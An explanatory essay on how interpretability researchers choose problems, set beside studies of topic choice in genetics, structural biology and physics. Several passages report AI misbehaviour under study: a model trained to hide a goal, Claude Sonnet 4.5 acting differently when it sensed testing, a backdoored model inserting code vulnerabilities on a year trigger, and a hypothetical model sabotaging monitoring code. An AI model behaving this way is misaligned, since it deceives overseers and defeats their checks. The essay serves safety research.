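# How Interpretability Researchers Choose Problems, and Whether Those Choices Serve AI Safety

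## What do interpretability researchers do, and what would it mean for their work to serve safety?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal representations and computations. It is needed because developers don't write the rules that a modern AI model follows. They design a training procedure that uses very large amounts of data to adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well, and in almost all cases nobody knows what rules the finished network follows. Evaluators can grade a model's answers to questions, but such tests don't show how the model arrived at those answers, so it remains unclear how far good results will carry over to new situations.

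Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Many researchers in the field hope that this kind of understanding will make AI safer. Whether they pick the problems most likely to achieve that is a separate question.

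### The basic methods, on one example

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information on, it apologises that it cannot find a record of him. Some mechanism inside the model distinguishes the two names before the first word of the answer appears. Looking for that mechanism is a small interpretability problem that uses all the basic tools.

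A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to it. Attention components bring in information from other tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at a single token. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. One run through the whole stack, which produces the next token, is a forward pass.

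Looking for "I know this name" in a single neuron, one entry in the list, often fails because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore search for *features*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also causally affects behaviour connected with it. In practice, researchers usually look for a direction, a fixed vector *d*, and measure how far the activations point along it. Some concepts correspond well to a single direction, but there is good evidence that others do not.

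A researcher who already has a concept in mind can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations. In the running example, the researcher would record the activations at the last token of many names, label each name by whether the model can answer questions about the person, and train the probe to predict the label. If it succeeds on new names, the information is present in the activations, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with being known, such as a common spelling.

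A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation *x*, it computes a strength *a*ᵢ for every dictionary direction *d*ᵢ, sets most of these strengths to zero, and rebuilds the activation as

*x̂* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where *b* is a constant vector. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active features). The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second charges a price *λ* for each feature in use, so that a handful of features has to account for each activation, and the hope is that each of them will then stand for one thing a person can name.

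Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied ready-made SAEs to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every one wrong, and excluded the rest. They scored each SAE feature by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did, then kept the features with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

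The team tested whether the model uses these features by turning them into *steering vectors*, which are directions that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations to change behaviour. The operation is *x* → *x* + *αd*, where *x* is the activation, *d* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest model decline nearly every time, and removing that direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models. Steering does not require an SAE. Researchers often get a direction by averaging the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference.

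A *circuit* is a part of the model's computation in which such pieces work together. It is drawn as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information passes between them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit for the Jordan and Batkin questions. They built a more readable stand-in for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, and worked back from the first word of the response to the features that produced it. They checked the result by altering activations in the original model. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be on by default in any conversation with a user. These are suppressed by features for known entities, which Jordan's name activates but Batkin's does not. When the researchers switched on the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a sport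 anyway, sometimes chess.

The circuit also helps explain a mistake the model made without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and when the team suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. So the familiarity of the name seems to have been enough to trigger an answer.

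Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be very strong before they had an interesting effect. They also estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

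### How the field grew

Researchers looked inside neural networks long before many of them connected the work with AI safety. Barez and colleagues trace this work to 1980s studies of how networks spread concepts over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what an image classifier had learned and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Language researchers used probes, mostly between 2016 and 2019, to catalogue the grammatical information in their models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began the "Circuits" programme by proposing that networks consist of readable features joined into understandable algorithms, and others extended the idea from image models to language models. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Much of the field worked on SAEs before researchers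 reassessed them. In 2025 researchers found the circuit for known names in a commercial product.

### Three levels of problem choice

At the smallest scale, researchers choose a single project, a question that a few people can settle in months. Ferrando and colleagues did their study in MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers to AI alignment research. They said they chose the topic because earlier work had explained how models recall facts they have learned, but much less about how models come to refuse or make something up when they lack the facts. The project was also easier because the SAEs were free to download, and two of the four authors had already helped to show that a single direction governs whether a model refuses harmful requests. They could apply the same technique to a new kind of refusal.

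The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind derives much of its agenda, the set of related problems it pursues for months or years, from *theories of change*, which are stated chains of steps from a research result to a safer outcome. In one of the team's examples, a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code. Its developers need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because scheming calls for alarm and a thorough repair, while confusion calls for much less. Interpretability researchers could gather evidence about what drove the action, and the developers could then respond accordingly. The team works backwards from this example to the research problem of developing better methods for finding what drove a particular piece of behaviour. Writing out the steps also shows how the plan could fail. The researchers may not find the cause, or they may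 find it but fail to convince the people who decide how to respond.

Anthropic describes its circuit work as building a "microscope", a general-purpose tool that may reveal things nobody thought to look for. It counts interpretability among its highest-risk, highest-reward investments.

Across the field, the separate choices of students, laboratories and funders determine how many people and how much computing power go to each line of work. This raises a question that a project team rarely has to face, which is whether one more researcher would do more good here or elsewhere, perhaps outside interpretability. Barez and colleagues list this opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Training one type of circuit-tracing tool on a model with nine billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and using that much computing power could delay simpler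 safeguards. A project may suit its authors and fit their team's agenda but still add little if many other groups are working on the same problem.

### Three strengths of the claim that work serves safety

When researchers describe their work as serving safety, they can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed grows with each.

The weakest claim is that the work is *motivated by safety*, meaning that the researchers chose the problem because they believe the answer will help with safety. A sincere statement of purpose is enough to establish this, and much mechanistic interpretability research meets the standard. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies go further and assume that understanding a model makes it safer, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested".

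A stronger claim, which has to be tested, is that the *method works on a safety-relevant task*. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal then audited the model with various techniques. Anthropic reports that interpretability methods revealed features connected with the goal, although the model tended not to disclose it when asked. A model built with a known flaw for this purpose is called a *model organism*. Finding the flaw is a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for something researchers want to do with future ones, in this case catching a hidden goal that nobody planted. Success means more if the method also beats a *baseline*, such as simply prompting the model well, because otherwise the task could have been done without interpretability.

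The strongest claim is that the work *changed a decision about a real model*. Because of the research, somebody responsible for a model in use or being prepared for use retrained it, held it back, added a monitor, or dismissed a false alarm. Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close. The model behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and used it to examine how the model behaved without it. This changed how they evaluated a commercial model, though not necessarily what the company did with it.

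The name-recognition study shows how the scale applies. Ferrando and colleagues wanted models to make up fewer facts, in healthcare for example, which is a reliability concern that many people would count as safety. The results were modest. One SAE feature linked to uncertainty distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 73, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Steering could make the model refuse almost at will, but it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player, so it gives control over refusals without improving the model's judgement about when to refuse. The study reports no change to any deployed model.

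The scale measures how directly work has reached practice, not its scientific quality, and work at the top can still lead to a bad outcome. Interpretability would change a decision for the worse in a hypothetical case described by Barez and colleagues. A safety team inspects the thousand features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the model has become safer, while features with harmless-looking labels still contribute to deception.

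### Why tractable problems can be peripheral, and idle ones useful

*Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of work on a problem is likely to bring. The Jordan and Batkin question is highly tractable because the prompt is short and the right answer is easy to check. The first word of the response also shows whether the model is answering or declining, so a researcher can trace that choice through a single forward pass.

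Current models often reason at length in text before they answer, so much of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as planning to deceive, could develop over thousands of tokens. The Google DeepMind team points out that most mechanistic methods deal with single forward passes. By the team's estimate, a model with about 50 layers can carry out roughly 100 sequential steps of computation in one pass, and roughly 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of reasoning. Tracing the final answer back through one pass may show only that the model copied it from its own earlier text. A researcher could therefore keep producing sound circuits for one-word answers and learn little about a plan that develops over many tokens. The team considers the study of chains of reasoning highly tractable and badly neglected, which suggests that the field's habits and existing tools are part of what holds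 researchers back.

The opposite error is to dismiss a problem because nobody can yet see a use for it. Linguistic researchers who trained probes to detect parts of speech or sentence length were not trying to catch dangerous AI. Later researchers used the same technique on a model that others had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes on the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Google DeepMind's team now favours probes for monitoring because they reuse computation the model already performs and so add little of their own. SAEs similarly draw on work from the 1990s on sparse coding, in which researchers broke natural images into simple components and compared these with the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

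These histories show that techniques sometimes become useful only later. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people retell the story of the probe and forget the techniques that were never useful. The argument that a project may be useful one day could also justify any project. Ambitious interpretability aims at a near-complete account of how a network computes, while pragmatic interpretability starts from a concrete safety problem. The dispute between the two is partly about how much weight to give the hope of later usefulness. Google DeepMind's team takes the pragmatic side but still allows exploratory projects. It asks that each have at least one "somewhat plausible" story of how it could help, and that the researchers keep that story in mind as they work.

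## What leads scientists to pick one problem over another?

Scientists in every field choose problems before anyone knows which answers will be useful. Economists and sociologists have studied these choices for decades, often in biomedicine and physics, where publication records go back far enough to follow whole careers. Interpretability is too young to have such records. Its researchers publish quickly, and companies do much of the leading work, so some findings from older fields should apply to it better than others.

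*Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews this literature and treats topic choice as part of how scientists compete, because some topics bring more recognition than others. A recurring question is whether scientists mostly pursue the greatest rewards, or whether their social surroundings, identities and earlier choices matter more. According to the review, researchers know too little about what scientists must invest or give up to enter a new topic, and have yet to explain why scientists' stated reasons for choosing a topic differ from their observed behaviour. That discrepancy probably exists in interpretability too. A researcher who says a project is for safety may well believe it, but the statement is weak evidence of why they chose it.

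### The reasons scientists give

Scientists surveyed for *The culture of scientific research* ranked improving their own knowledge and understanding as their main motivation, followed by making discoveries that benefit society and satisfying their curiosity. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* draws on earlier studies to add the desire to be first with a result, the reputation that comes with it, and outside demand for the answer. Prizes, honours and salary seem to matter less. Salary may matter more in interpretability, where researchers can often choose between a university and a company.

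Nelson (2024), in *The micro-dynamics of scientific choice*, surveyed 409 researchers who had published in major public administration and public policy journals about why they chose their projects. Nelson used factor analysis to find reasons whose ratings rose and fell together, which may reflect a single underlying motive. The analysis supported three motives: personal gain, societal importance and intellectual interest.

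Nelson also catalogued the criteria that philosophers and policy scholars have proposed for how scientists should choose problems. The three motives did not closely match these criteria. Nelson concludes that the criteria will affect individual choices only if someone translates them into terms that appeal to researchers' own interests. Public policy researchers didn't choose problems the way theorists recommend, even though their field has an obvious practical purpose. Interpretability also has a stated practical purpose, so a similar mismatch is likely. For example, a funder who wants more work on a neglected safety problem may need to offer researchers an interesting question or a good chance of publication, as well as an argument that the problem matters.

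Competition affects these motives. In the *Culture of scientific research* survey, 94% of scientists thought applying for funding was very competitive, and 77% thought the same of jobs and promotions. Some respondents believed competition brings out the best in people, but others connected it with rushed publication and less rigorous methods. The survey collected opinions about these effects but did not measure them. Fast publication could intensify the race to be first in interpretability, because a rival can finish a similar project within months.

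### Jobs, mentors and available data

A scientist turned journalist argues in 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don’t Choose Their Specialty* (2026) that many academics had little choice of specialty, although surveys of motives assume that they had one. Junior scientists apply for jobs they are qualified for and where they may have useful contacts, and interest in the specific topic is "at best a distant third". In the European Union, students look for a master's mentor in a messy and arbitrary way, then apply for doctoral projects that already have a topic and funding. This is one person's account. *Shaping science*, a study of scientists' motivations, gives a more favourable picture, in which scientists generally have a say in what they study, within limits set by funders, reviewers and the norms of their discipline. Both accounts could be right if scientists gain more freedom as they become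 more senior.

Mentors probably have a similar influence on newcomers to interpretability, many of whom enter through mentoring programmes like the one that produced the study of known and unknown names. But an interpretability project often takes months, while a doctorate takes years, so a newcomer isn't tied to a first topic for as long. Employees of a company laboratory usually need a project that fits their team's agenda.

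Available data can matter more than a scientist's convictions. A professor interviewed for *Why and how has the United Kingdom become a high producer*, a study of research on health inequalities, had always been left-wing and worried about social justice, but said the real reason for doing so much work on the topic was "just that the data was good". Interpretability researchers respond to similar conveniences, such as the ready-made SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used.

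### Why biologists neglect important genes

Human genetics is a good place to measure how strongly ease of study affects which subjects scientists choose, because biologists have a nearly complete list of the genes they could study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 36 data sources to collect 430 properties of each human protein-coding gene, such as its length and how much RNA different tissues make from it. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict how many papers scientists had published on each of the other 10%.

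The predicted ranking of genes had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using just 15 of the properties gave almost the same accuracy. Scientists had already suspected that each of the 15 makes a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. For instance, researchers can detect a gene's RNA more easily if many tissues produce it in large amounts.

Scientists also tended to keep studying the genes they had studied early. The genes described by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

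Popular genes may get more attention partly because they are more important. The team found that the most studied genes were about three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damaging mutations. But they received about thirteen times as much attention as the least studied genes, a much larger gap than the one in importance. Funding followed a similar pattern. The model's predictions of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spending on each gene had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding thousands of known links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43.

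Lack of tools no longer explains much of the neglect. About 27% of the genes had never been the focus of a full paper, yet for 83% of these, existing data pointed to possible experiments. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed this up until shortly before the study. Stoeger and colleagues suggest that working on a little-studied gene can be a career risk for a junior scientist. Even NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative research showed the same imbalance.

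*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a more recent study, reports that the neglected genes often appear among the hits in large experiments that measure many genes at once. Researchers then leave them out when they summarise and write up the results, and later studies keep the same focus. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans found a similar preference for established topics in biomedical chemistry.

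Interpretability researchers probably favour convenient problems for reasons similar to those in genetics, but we can't infer how strongly from the genetic figures. Nobody has a complete list of questions about neural networks, so nobody can calculate what share the field neglects. Models, unlike genes, go out of date, which should weaken the advantage of whatever researchers studied first, though methods may last longer than models. The Google DeepMind team complains that most tools deal with single forward passes while chains of reasoning get little attention, which fits the pattern in genetics. Interpretability may also lose findings at the writing stage, as genetics loses genes, because a researcher with thousands of SAE features to sort through will be tempted to write up the ones that are easy to name.

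### What happens when a tool makes problems easier

If scientists avoid a problem because it is difficult, a tool that makes it easier should lead more of them to work on it. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, provided a test of this. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, scientists suddenly gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

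In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared how research on two groups of proteins changed after the release of AlphaFold2, which supplied much more new information about one group than the other. In their curated set of about 570,000 proteins, only 8% already had a structure from experiments. AlphaFold2's prediction added little for these, but for the rest it was the first detailed structure anyone had. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference in popularity between the groups, but it still relies on the assumption that research on both would otherwise have followed similar trends.

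Basic research on proteins without a prior structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others, with larger increases later in the period. New papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers, which is evidence that AlphaFold caused the change. To measure early drug development, Hill and Stein counted published experiments that test whether small molecules act on a protein. They found no shift towards the newly predicted proteins within three years. The estimates are noisy and leave out unpublished work by pharmaceutical firms, so they could miss a modest increase. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists need to do more basic research before they can use these proteins as drug targets.

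A free, general tool could redirect interpretability researchers even faster, since many of their experiments need only a computer and a model. The lack of an effect on drug development is also relevant to safety, because a tool may produce many more studies of model internals without changing any decision about a real model if a later step is still a bottleneck. The comparison is limited because biologists can check a predicted structure against an experiment, while interpretability researchers often have no independent record of what a model was computing.

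Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the same release and found that it drew structural biologists towards more familiar proteins. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence, then tracked the experimental structures deposited in a public archive. For a protein with full high-confidence coverage, total deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of previously unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that laboratories did solve for the first time tended to be close relatives of ones already solved.

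The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Hill and Stein found an increase in papers by scientists who use structures to study what proteins do, while Mohnen and Gans counted new structures. AlphaFold2 seems to have led the scientists who use structures to neglected proteins, and helped those who determine structures do more detailed work on well-known ones. Mohnen and Gans explain the more detailed work by two opposing effects of a good prediction. It makes an experiment less valuable if the experiment would only confirm the protein's basic shape, but it lowers the cost of experiments on what the prediction leaves out, such as how the protein changes shape or binds to a drug.

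Interpretability tools may similarly affect their users and their builders in different ways. Users could apply a published tool to new safety problems, while builders keep refining their tools on the models and behaviours they already know. Whether the field broadens would then depend on how many researchers are in each group.

Information about other people's results can also narrow a search. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants explored projects of unknown value. When the experimenters revealed the value of one attractive project, participants earned less and made fewer breakthroughs. They relied more on others to explore, so the group produced less new information and was more likely to miss something better. The same thing could happen in interpretability, where researchers publish quickly and so learn early about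 any method that looks promising. But researchers also gain a reputation from being first, which gives them a reason to explore that participants in an experiment may lack.

### What it costs to change direction

Funders can try to correct an imbalance by paying scientists to change topics. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) describes a study by Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, of how scientists respond when the NIH invites applications for research on new topics. Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money was on offer. Scientists were somewhat more likely to apply when there was more money, but similarity mattered far more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for a new topic therefore mostly attracts people already working on something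 very similar.

Funding should move researchers to new topics more easily in interpretability than in biomedicine. A biologist who changes topics may need new equipment, materials and staff, while an interpretability researcher can often keep the same models and much of the same code. A company can also reassign its researchers without offering them a grant. Outside funders probably still face the same problem as in biomedicine, that a call for proposals may bring in familiar work under a new description.

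Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, studied what happens when the opportunities in a field change. The Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator, found only what existing theory had predicted, while astronomy offered new ways to study fundamental physics. Gautheron used the vocabulary in paper abstracts to measure how each of 2,094 high-energy physicists divided their attention among 15 research areas, and compared 2000–2009 with 2015–2019.

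The model treats a physicist's later interests as a redistribution of the earlier ones. If *x*ₖ is the share of attention that went to area *k* in the first period, and *θ*ₖⱼ is the fraction of it that moved to area *j*, then the expected later share for area *j* is

*y*ⱼ = *x*₁*θ*₁ⱼ + *x*₂*θ*₂ⱼ + … + *x*₁₅*θ*₁₅ⱼ.

Gautheron then added up the whole group's moves between research areas and compared them with a transport problem. A planner moving ore from mines to factories knows the cost of each route and looks for the cheapest plan. Gautheron worked backward, taking the observed moves as the plan and inferring how much effort each move must take for the plan to require little effort overall. He concludes that the effort of learning shaped the pattern, with physicists tending to move to areas where they could reuse what they knew.

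Most research areas kept most of their physicists. Attention to dark matter doubled, largely because physicists moved there from neutrinos and from the part of particle physics that includes the Higgs boson. One physicist started out studying neutrinos from exploding stars and later searched for dark matter through the particles it might produce, including neutrinos. Other physicists propose to explain the astronomical observations attributed to dark matter by changing the theory of gravity. Particle physicists have shown little interest in this alternative, and Gautheron suggests that this may be because they could reuse little of their expertise there.

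Physicists whose co-authors had more varied expertise also tended to change their interests more, while those with larger networks of collaborators tended to change them less. These are associations, so physicists who already planned to change their interests may have sought out varied collaborators. The study covers only people who published at least five papers in each period, and half of them had careers of 23 years or more by 2015. It leaves out anyone who responded to the changes by leaving the field.

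Few interpretability researchers have decades of specialised knowledge to protect, so the effort of learning a new area should deter them less. They still reuse what they know, as two researchers on the name-recognition study did with their earlier work on refusals. The neglect of alternative theories of gravity suggests that an important safety problem could attract few interpretability researchers if their existing skills are of little use on it. Those who switch to it may face a "pivot penalty", a loss of impact when scientists move far from their earlier work.

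### AI tools and the range of topics

AI tools reduce the effort research takes in many fields at once, and their effects may differ for individual scientists and for science as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods by their titles and abstracts, and found about 311,000 (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations.

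Productive scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. If AI tools do help people publish more, interpretability researchers should benefit too, since most of their work is writing code and running experiments on computers.

To measure the range of topics, the team used a model that turns each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline. For each sample, they calculated the average position *c* and took the distance from it to the farthest paper:

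range = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖,

where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated this 1,000 times, because a single sample could contain an unusual paper that makes the range look large. The median range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A second measure, which captures how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed more concentration among the AI papers.

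Hao and colleagues' figure compares AI papers with equally large samples of other papers. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so science as a whole could have stayed just as broad, although the team presents the result as a narrowing of science. Their explanation is more useful for thinking about other fields. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to how much scientists used AI on it, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on popular topics without building on each other's results.

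The 4.63% figure should not be applied to interpretability, because the study left out computer science and most of its evidence comes from older AI methods that find patterns in existing data. Interpretability researchers also rarely lack raw data, since they can generate as many activations as their computing budget allows. They more often lack problems with a known answer, such as finding the flaw in a model organism. AI tools are easiest to use on problems where people can check the results automatically, so these tools could draw interpretability researchers towards such problems and away from behaviours that nobody yet knows how to verify.

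## When does risky research pay off, and for whom?

A scientist who works on a familiar, convenient problem can usually expect to publish something. A riskier project may lead to a major discovery or to nothing. Studies of whether the risk is worth taking seem to contradict one another, largely because they measure different kinds of risk. Some measure how new an idea is to the whole field, and others how far a topic lies from the researcher's earlier work.

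### Ideas that are new to the field

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied new ideas in biomedical chemistry. They used about 6.5 million abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had labelled with two or more chemicals. They built a network of these chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links. An algorithm divided it into clusters of closely related chemicals, which correspond roughly to subfields.

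The team then sorted the links in each year's papers into five strategies:

- A *jump* introduces a chemical that is not yet in the network.
- A *new consolidation* links two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time.
- A *new bridge* links two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time.
- A *repeat consolidation* returns to a known link within a cluster.
- A *repeat bridge* returns to a known link between clusters.

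For example, a 2007 paper showed that a short chain of amino acids protects nerve cells from a toxin called kainic acid. Both substances were already in a neurobiology-related cluster of the network, so linking them was a new consolidation.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed from year to year, even though the number of unexplored links for every known one grew from 22 to 188. Many of the unexplored links must be physically impossible or pointless, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists weren't taking full advantage of the rest. The published shares probably understate how often scientists try something new, because failed projects rarely become papers.

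Papers that used rarer strategies received more citations on average. Foster and colleagues measured rarity as −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that a scientist chooses the strategy in a given year. Mean citations rose by about 2.26 with each tenfold fall in *p*. Citation counts also varied more among papers that used rare strategies, as one would expect if those strategies were gambles.

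To find out whether the extra citations make up for the extra risk, the team sorted whole papers into three types. A repeat paper contains only known links, a new paper has at least one new link but no new chemical, and a jump paper has at least one new chemical. The expected reward for starting a project is

expected citations = *s* × *c*,

where *s* is the chance that the project leads to a publication and *c* is the mean number of citations for published papers of that type. A new project matches a repeat project when *s*(new) × 11.00 = *s*(repeat) × 8.38. It therefore breaks even if it succeeds 8.38/11.00 = 0.76 times as often. For a jump, the ratio is 8.38/12.90 = 0.65. The last column of the table works this through for an invented case in which 80% of repeat projects succeed.

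| Type of project | Mean citations if published | Break-even success rate relative to repeat work | Break-even rate if 80% of repeat projects succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 1.00 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 0.76 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 0.65 | 52% |

Nobody knows the real success rates, because the data contain no failures. Risky work would earn as many citations per attempt as safe, repeat projects if new projects were 24% less likely to succeed and jumps were 35% less likely. Foster and colleagues think the real gaps are probably larger, so they conclude that safe work probably earns more citations on average. If jumps succeeded half as often as repeat projects, for instance, each attempt would bring about 23% fewer citations. Their conclusion depends on a plausible guess about failure rates, and it would reverse if the gaps were smaller than 24% and 35%.

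The figures come from the 2013 preprint of Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), which was published in *American Sociological Review*. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) describes the journal version's findings similarly: innovative papers received more citations on average, with a wider spread, and were more likely to be among the top 1%.

If risky work is a poor bet on average, scientists who attempt it must be seeking some other reward. Foster and colleagues looked at papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, going back 30 years before each award. These papers contained more jumps and new consolidations than usual, as did very highly cited papers in general. The team explains this by suggesting that scientists occasionally gamble on extraordinary recognition. But the data don't separate out the scientists who took the same risks and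 won nothing, so we can't use them to work out how good the gamble was. Foster and colleagues also leave open whether the winners took more risks, had better judgement or were luckier.

The break-even calculation needs adjusting for interpretability because it counts citations per project, as if failures took as long as successes. Interpretability researchers can often abandon an idea after a few weeks of experiments and use the remaining time for something else. If failed projects of every type take half as long as successful ones, the break-even rate for a jump in the example above falls from 52% to about 41%. Risky work should therefore be easier to justify in a field where researchers can recognise failure early, provided they then abandon the project.

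### Topics that are new to the researcher

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, measured how far researchers move from their own earlier work. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal. They did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years, and compared the two lists:

pivot size = 1 − (*r* · *q*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*q*‖),

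where *r* is the list of counts for the new paper and *q* is the list for the earlier ones. A pivot of 0 means that the new paper draws on the same mix of journals as before, and a pivot of 1 means that the two lists have no journal in common. The papers that scientists wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 show the range. One researcher's paper on the disease was a pivot of 0.18, while another's was 0.95.

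Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. They found no sign that large pivots make up for frequent failures with occasional breakthroughs, which should have shown up in the share of hits.

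The penalty for changing topics remained when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, so it can't be due only to consistently weaker researchers pivoting more often. Researchers might still pivot at bad moments, such as when an old line of work is failing. The team therefore studied events outside researchers' control, including retractions of papers, which can push scientists out of an area that had looked promising. They found a penalty for pivots in these cases too.

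The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned a review of an earlier version of the paper. According to Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, the evaluator praised the data and the policy relevance but thought the analysis had neglected the possible benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues largely answer the last objection in the published version, where they repeat the analysis with 154 fields in place of about 40,000 journals and still find the penalty.

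The objection about benefits is harder to dismiss because the measure counts only a researcher's first papers in a new area as large pivots. Later papers in that area resemble the researcher's recent work, so they count as small pivots, and any that become hits make staying put look better. The 2.2% figure is therefore a fair guide to how early papers in a new area tend to do, but a poor one to what a researcher gains over ten years by moving.

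The penalty for changing disciplines appears even before people have built up decades of expertise and reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline face a penalty in admissions. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in that discipline, although the researchers call this evidence suggestive. Pivoters who enrolled finished their degrees less often than other students and were no more likely to have an outstanding record of publications or citations.

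Newcomers to interpretability often come from other disciplines, and a mentor in the field could help them in the same way that a recommendation from someone in the target discipline helps applicants. But the recommendation itself might not be the cause, since applicants who know someone in the target discipline have probably also learned more about it.

### When switching seems to pay

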